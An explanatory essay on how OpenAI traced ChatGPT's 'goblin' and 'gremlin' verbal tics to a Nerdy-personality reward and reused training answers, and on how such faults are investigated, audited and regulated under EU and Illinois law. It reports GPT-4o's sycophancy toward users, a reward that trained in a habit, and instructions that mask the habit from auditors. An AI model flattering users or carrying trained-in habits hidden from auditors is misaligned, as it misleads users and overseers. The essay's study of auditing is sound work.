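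In November 2025, users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

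Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and some users complained that the word appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI then found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality setting, whose system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

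Suppose 100,000 responses contained 75 mentions. The 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 50, or 2 per 100 responses, and the other 97,500 would contain 25, or about 0.026 per 100. The Nerdy rate is therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere, whatever the total number of mentions. Dividing Nerdy's 66.7% share of mentions by its 2.5% share of responses gives only about 27, because that compares the Nerdy rate with an average that includes Nerdy responses.

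#### From the setting to the reward

This concentration has other possible explanations. People who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games, and the system prompt's request for playful language explained part of the habit. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

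OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that could produce this percentage is 21, with the reward favouring creature words in 16. If the reward were equally likely to favour or disfavour creature words in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favour them in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time. The reward therefore probably does favour creature words, but the size of the preference is unknown, so outsiders can't calculate how far training would have amplified it.

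The comparison also did not use matched pairs. Answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, and the reward may have been higher because of that playfulness. Scoring two answers that differ only in "a little goblin of a bug" and "a little nuisance of a bug" would separate the effect of the word from the effect of the playfulness.

#### From one setting to the others

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, so the reward alone didn't explain why goblins appeared in other answers. Staff tracked how often answers with and without the prompt mentioned goblins during training, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

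A setting's share of mentions can't reveal this kind of spread. In the invented example, if both rates triple, Nerdy responses contain 150 mentions and the others contain 75, so Nerdy's share is still two-thirds. But if the developer then retires the Nerdy setting, about 75 mentions remain, as many as there were in total at the start.

OpenAI suspects that it made the habit worse by reusing the model's own answers. Training for a playful style produced answers with creature words, and some of these answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It then found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter that removed every example that mentioned an animal would have deleted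 good ones too.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of spread in small open models. When the researchers taught a model to mention goblins only under a prompt that assigned it a persona, it did so in 63.8% of answers with that prompt and 0.4% of answers with other prompts. If the model had first learned the same habit without any system prompt, the figures were 72.8% and 68.0%. The earlier training alone produced goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts, so the persona training raised that figure by about 22 points, compared with almost nothing in a model without the earlier training.

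Sycophancy taught under a persona prompt also spread more widely if the model had first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt. The gap in sycophancy rates between the persona prompt and other prompts fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. These experiments trained models to imitate example answers instead of using rewards, so they make OpenAI's explanation more plausible but don't confirm it.

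#### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. This instruction suppresses the habit but leaves it in the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. An auditor who tested only the finished product could wrongly conclude that training had removed the habit, which might return when a developer used the same model with different instructions. Auditors should therefore test the model with and without the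 instruction.

### The steps of an investigation

If a fault is causing harm, the developer should restore an earlier version before looking for the cause, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a rollback undoes every change at once, so it can't show which one caused the fault. The developer needs to keep the withdrawn version, its reward signals and its training data for the later steps.

| Step | What the investigator does | Result that points to another cause |
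|---|---|---|
| Locate the behaviour | Compares its rate across personality settings, memory, topics and model versions | The rate is about the same in every setting |
| Compare rewards | Scores answers to the same task with and without the behaviour, using each reward signal | No signal favours the behaviour |
| Follow it through training | Measures its rate in saved versions of the model, with and without the suspect setting | The rate was already high before reinforcement learning began |
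| Search the training data | Counts examples of the behaviour and reads a sample of them | The behaviour is no more common than in ordinary text |
| Remove the cause and measure again | Retrains without the suspected cause and repeats the original measurement | The rate does not fall |

Retraining gives the strongest evidence, because each of the other steps can produce a misleading association. It is also the most expensive step, so an investigator may have to start with a smaller model or a shorter run. OpenAI's remedies for the creature words included removing the reward and filtering the data, so a drop in goblin mentions in a later model would not by itself show how much each remedy contributed. The repeated measurement should also cover other behaviours, because correcting one bias can create another.

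The same steps could have narrowed down the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI could have compared the new version with and without users' memories, then used the main reward and the ratings-based reward to score sycophantic and honest answers to the same prompts. If the sycophantic answers scored higher only on the ratings-based reward, the next test would be to retrain without the ratings.

### Why a word is easier to trace than a harm

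Harmful behaviour seldom has a marker as clear as the word "goblin", which software can count in millions of answers with almost no errors. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, point out that phrase counts measure surface language, whereas finding sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. To do this at scale, a developer needs a judge model, whose errors can obscure where the behaviour is concentrated.

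Suppose a harm is as unevenly distributed as the goblins in the example, occurring in 2% of Nerdy responses and 0.026% of others. The judge detects 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Nerdy responses | Other responses | Ratio | Nerdy share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2% | 0.026% | 78 | 67% |
| Flagged by the judge | 2.8% | 1.02% | 2.7 | 6.5% |

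The judge's false alarms are spread across all responses and far outnumber the few real cases outside the Nerdy setting. An investigator would still see a higher rate of alarms in Nerdy responses, but might not realise that most of the harm occurs there. False alarms also make it harder to search the training data.

People also notice odd words and complain about them, but a harm may affect only a few users who never report it or who give it good ratings, as the vulnerable users did in Williams and colleagues' simulation. Even though anyone could search for the word, OpenAI took about four months after its first count to trace it to the Nerdy setting.

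### What the record should contain

Outsiders can't inspect the rewards, training data and private conversations behind OpenAI's explanations, but they can test a public model for a known fault. For example, the developer Tim Duffy had created a sycophancy benchmark, syco-bench, by the time of the GPT-4o rollback, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. But a benchmark can't show which reward caused the fault. Outsiders need a record of the investigation to judge that. The table lists what the record should contain and what is missing from OpenAI's accounts.

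| Part of the record | What it should contain | What OpenAI's accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| System tested | Exact model version, date, system prompt, memory and personality settings | The wording of the emergency change to GPT-4o's system prompt |
| Alarm | Definition of the behaviour, sample size, counts and the judge's error rates | The counts behind the rise in creature words, and any measurement of GPT-4o's sycophancy |
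| Evidence for the cause | Every comparison, including those that found nothing, with the size of each effect | The number of datasets audited and the size of the reward's preference |
| Decisions | Who approved the release and the fix, and who objected | The number of testers who had doubts about GPT-4o |
| Fix | Each change, its date and the versions affected | The separate effect of each change |
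| Repeat measurement | The original measurement before and after the fix, plus checks for new faults | Results from a model trained entirely after the creature-word fix |
| Independent check | Who checked the work, what they could see and who paid them | Any such check |

Counts matter because a rise of 175% doesn't show how common the creature words were, and neither do users' complaints.

The model's name alone doesn't identify the version tested. Wu and colleagues note that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version that repeated itself less, but kept the same name for developers who use it. Tests from before and after that date could differ even if both are recorded under the same model name.

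The record should also specify what produced each reward. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the high scores for playful answers to human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal. An auditor would examine the evaluators' instructions and ratings if people gave the scores, or test the reward model with matched pairs if a model gave them.

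An independent auditor can check much of this without seeing users' private conversations. The developer can write synthetic prompts and profiles that reproduce the fault, store them with both versions' answers and scores, and let the auditor rerun the comparison. The auditor would still need access to the training system to confirm the cause.

### Laws that require monitoring or audits

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73). An amendment postponing the high-risk rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Legislators postponed the rules because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review's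 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The monitoring duties may already apply to some systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying from 2 August 2026 to certain high-risk systems covered by EU product laws. This is hard to reconcile with a general delay, so providers should check the final text for their kind of system.

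The amendment also affects bias audits. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as information about health or religion, to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process such data only in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

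Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that, unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers of the most powerful models to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

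Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and must report on its methods, the developer's internal controls and any material departures from the rules. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards.

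The audit covers compliance with rules on catastrophic risk, which the text defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to create weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Neither the sycophantic update nor the creature words would meet this definition.
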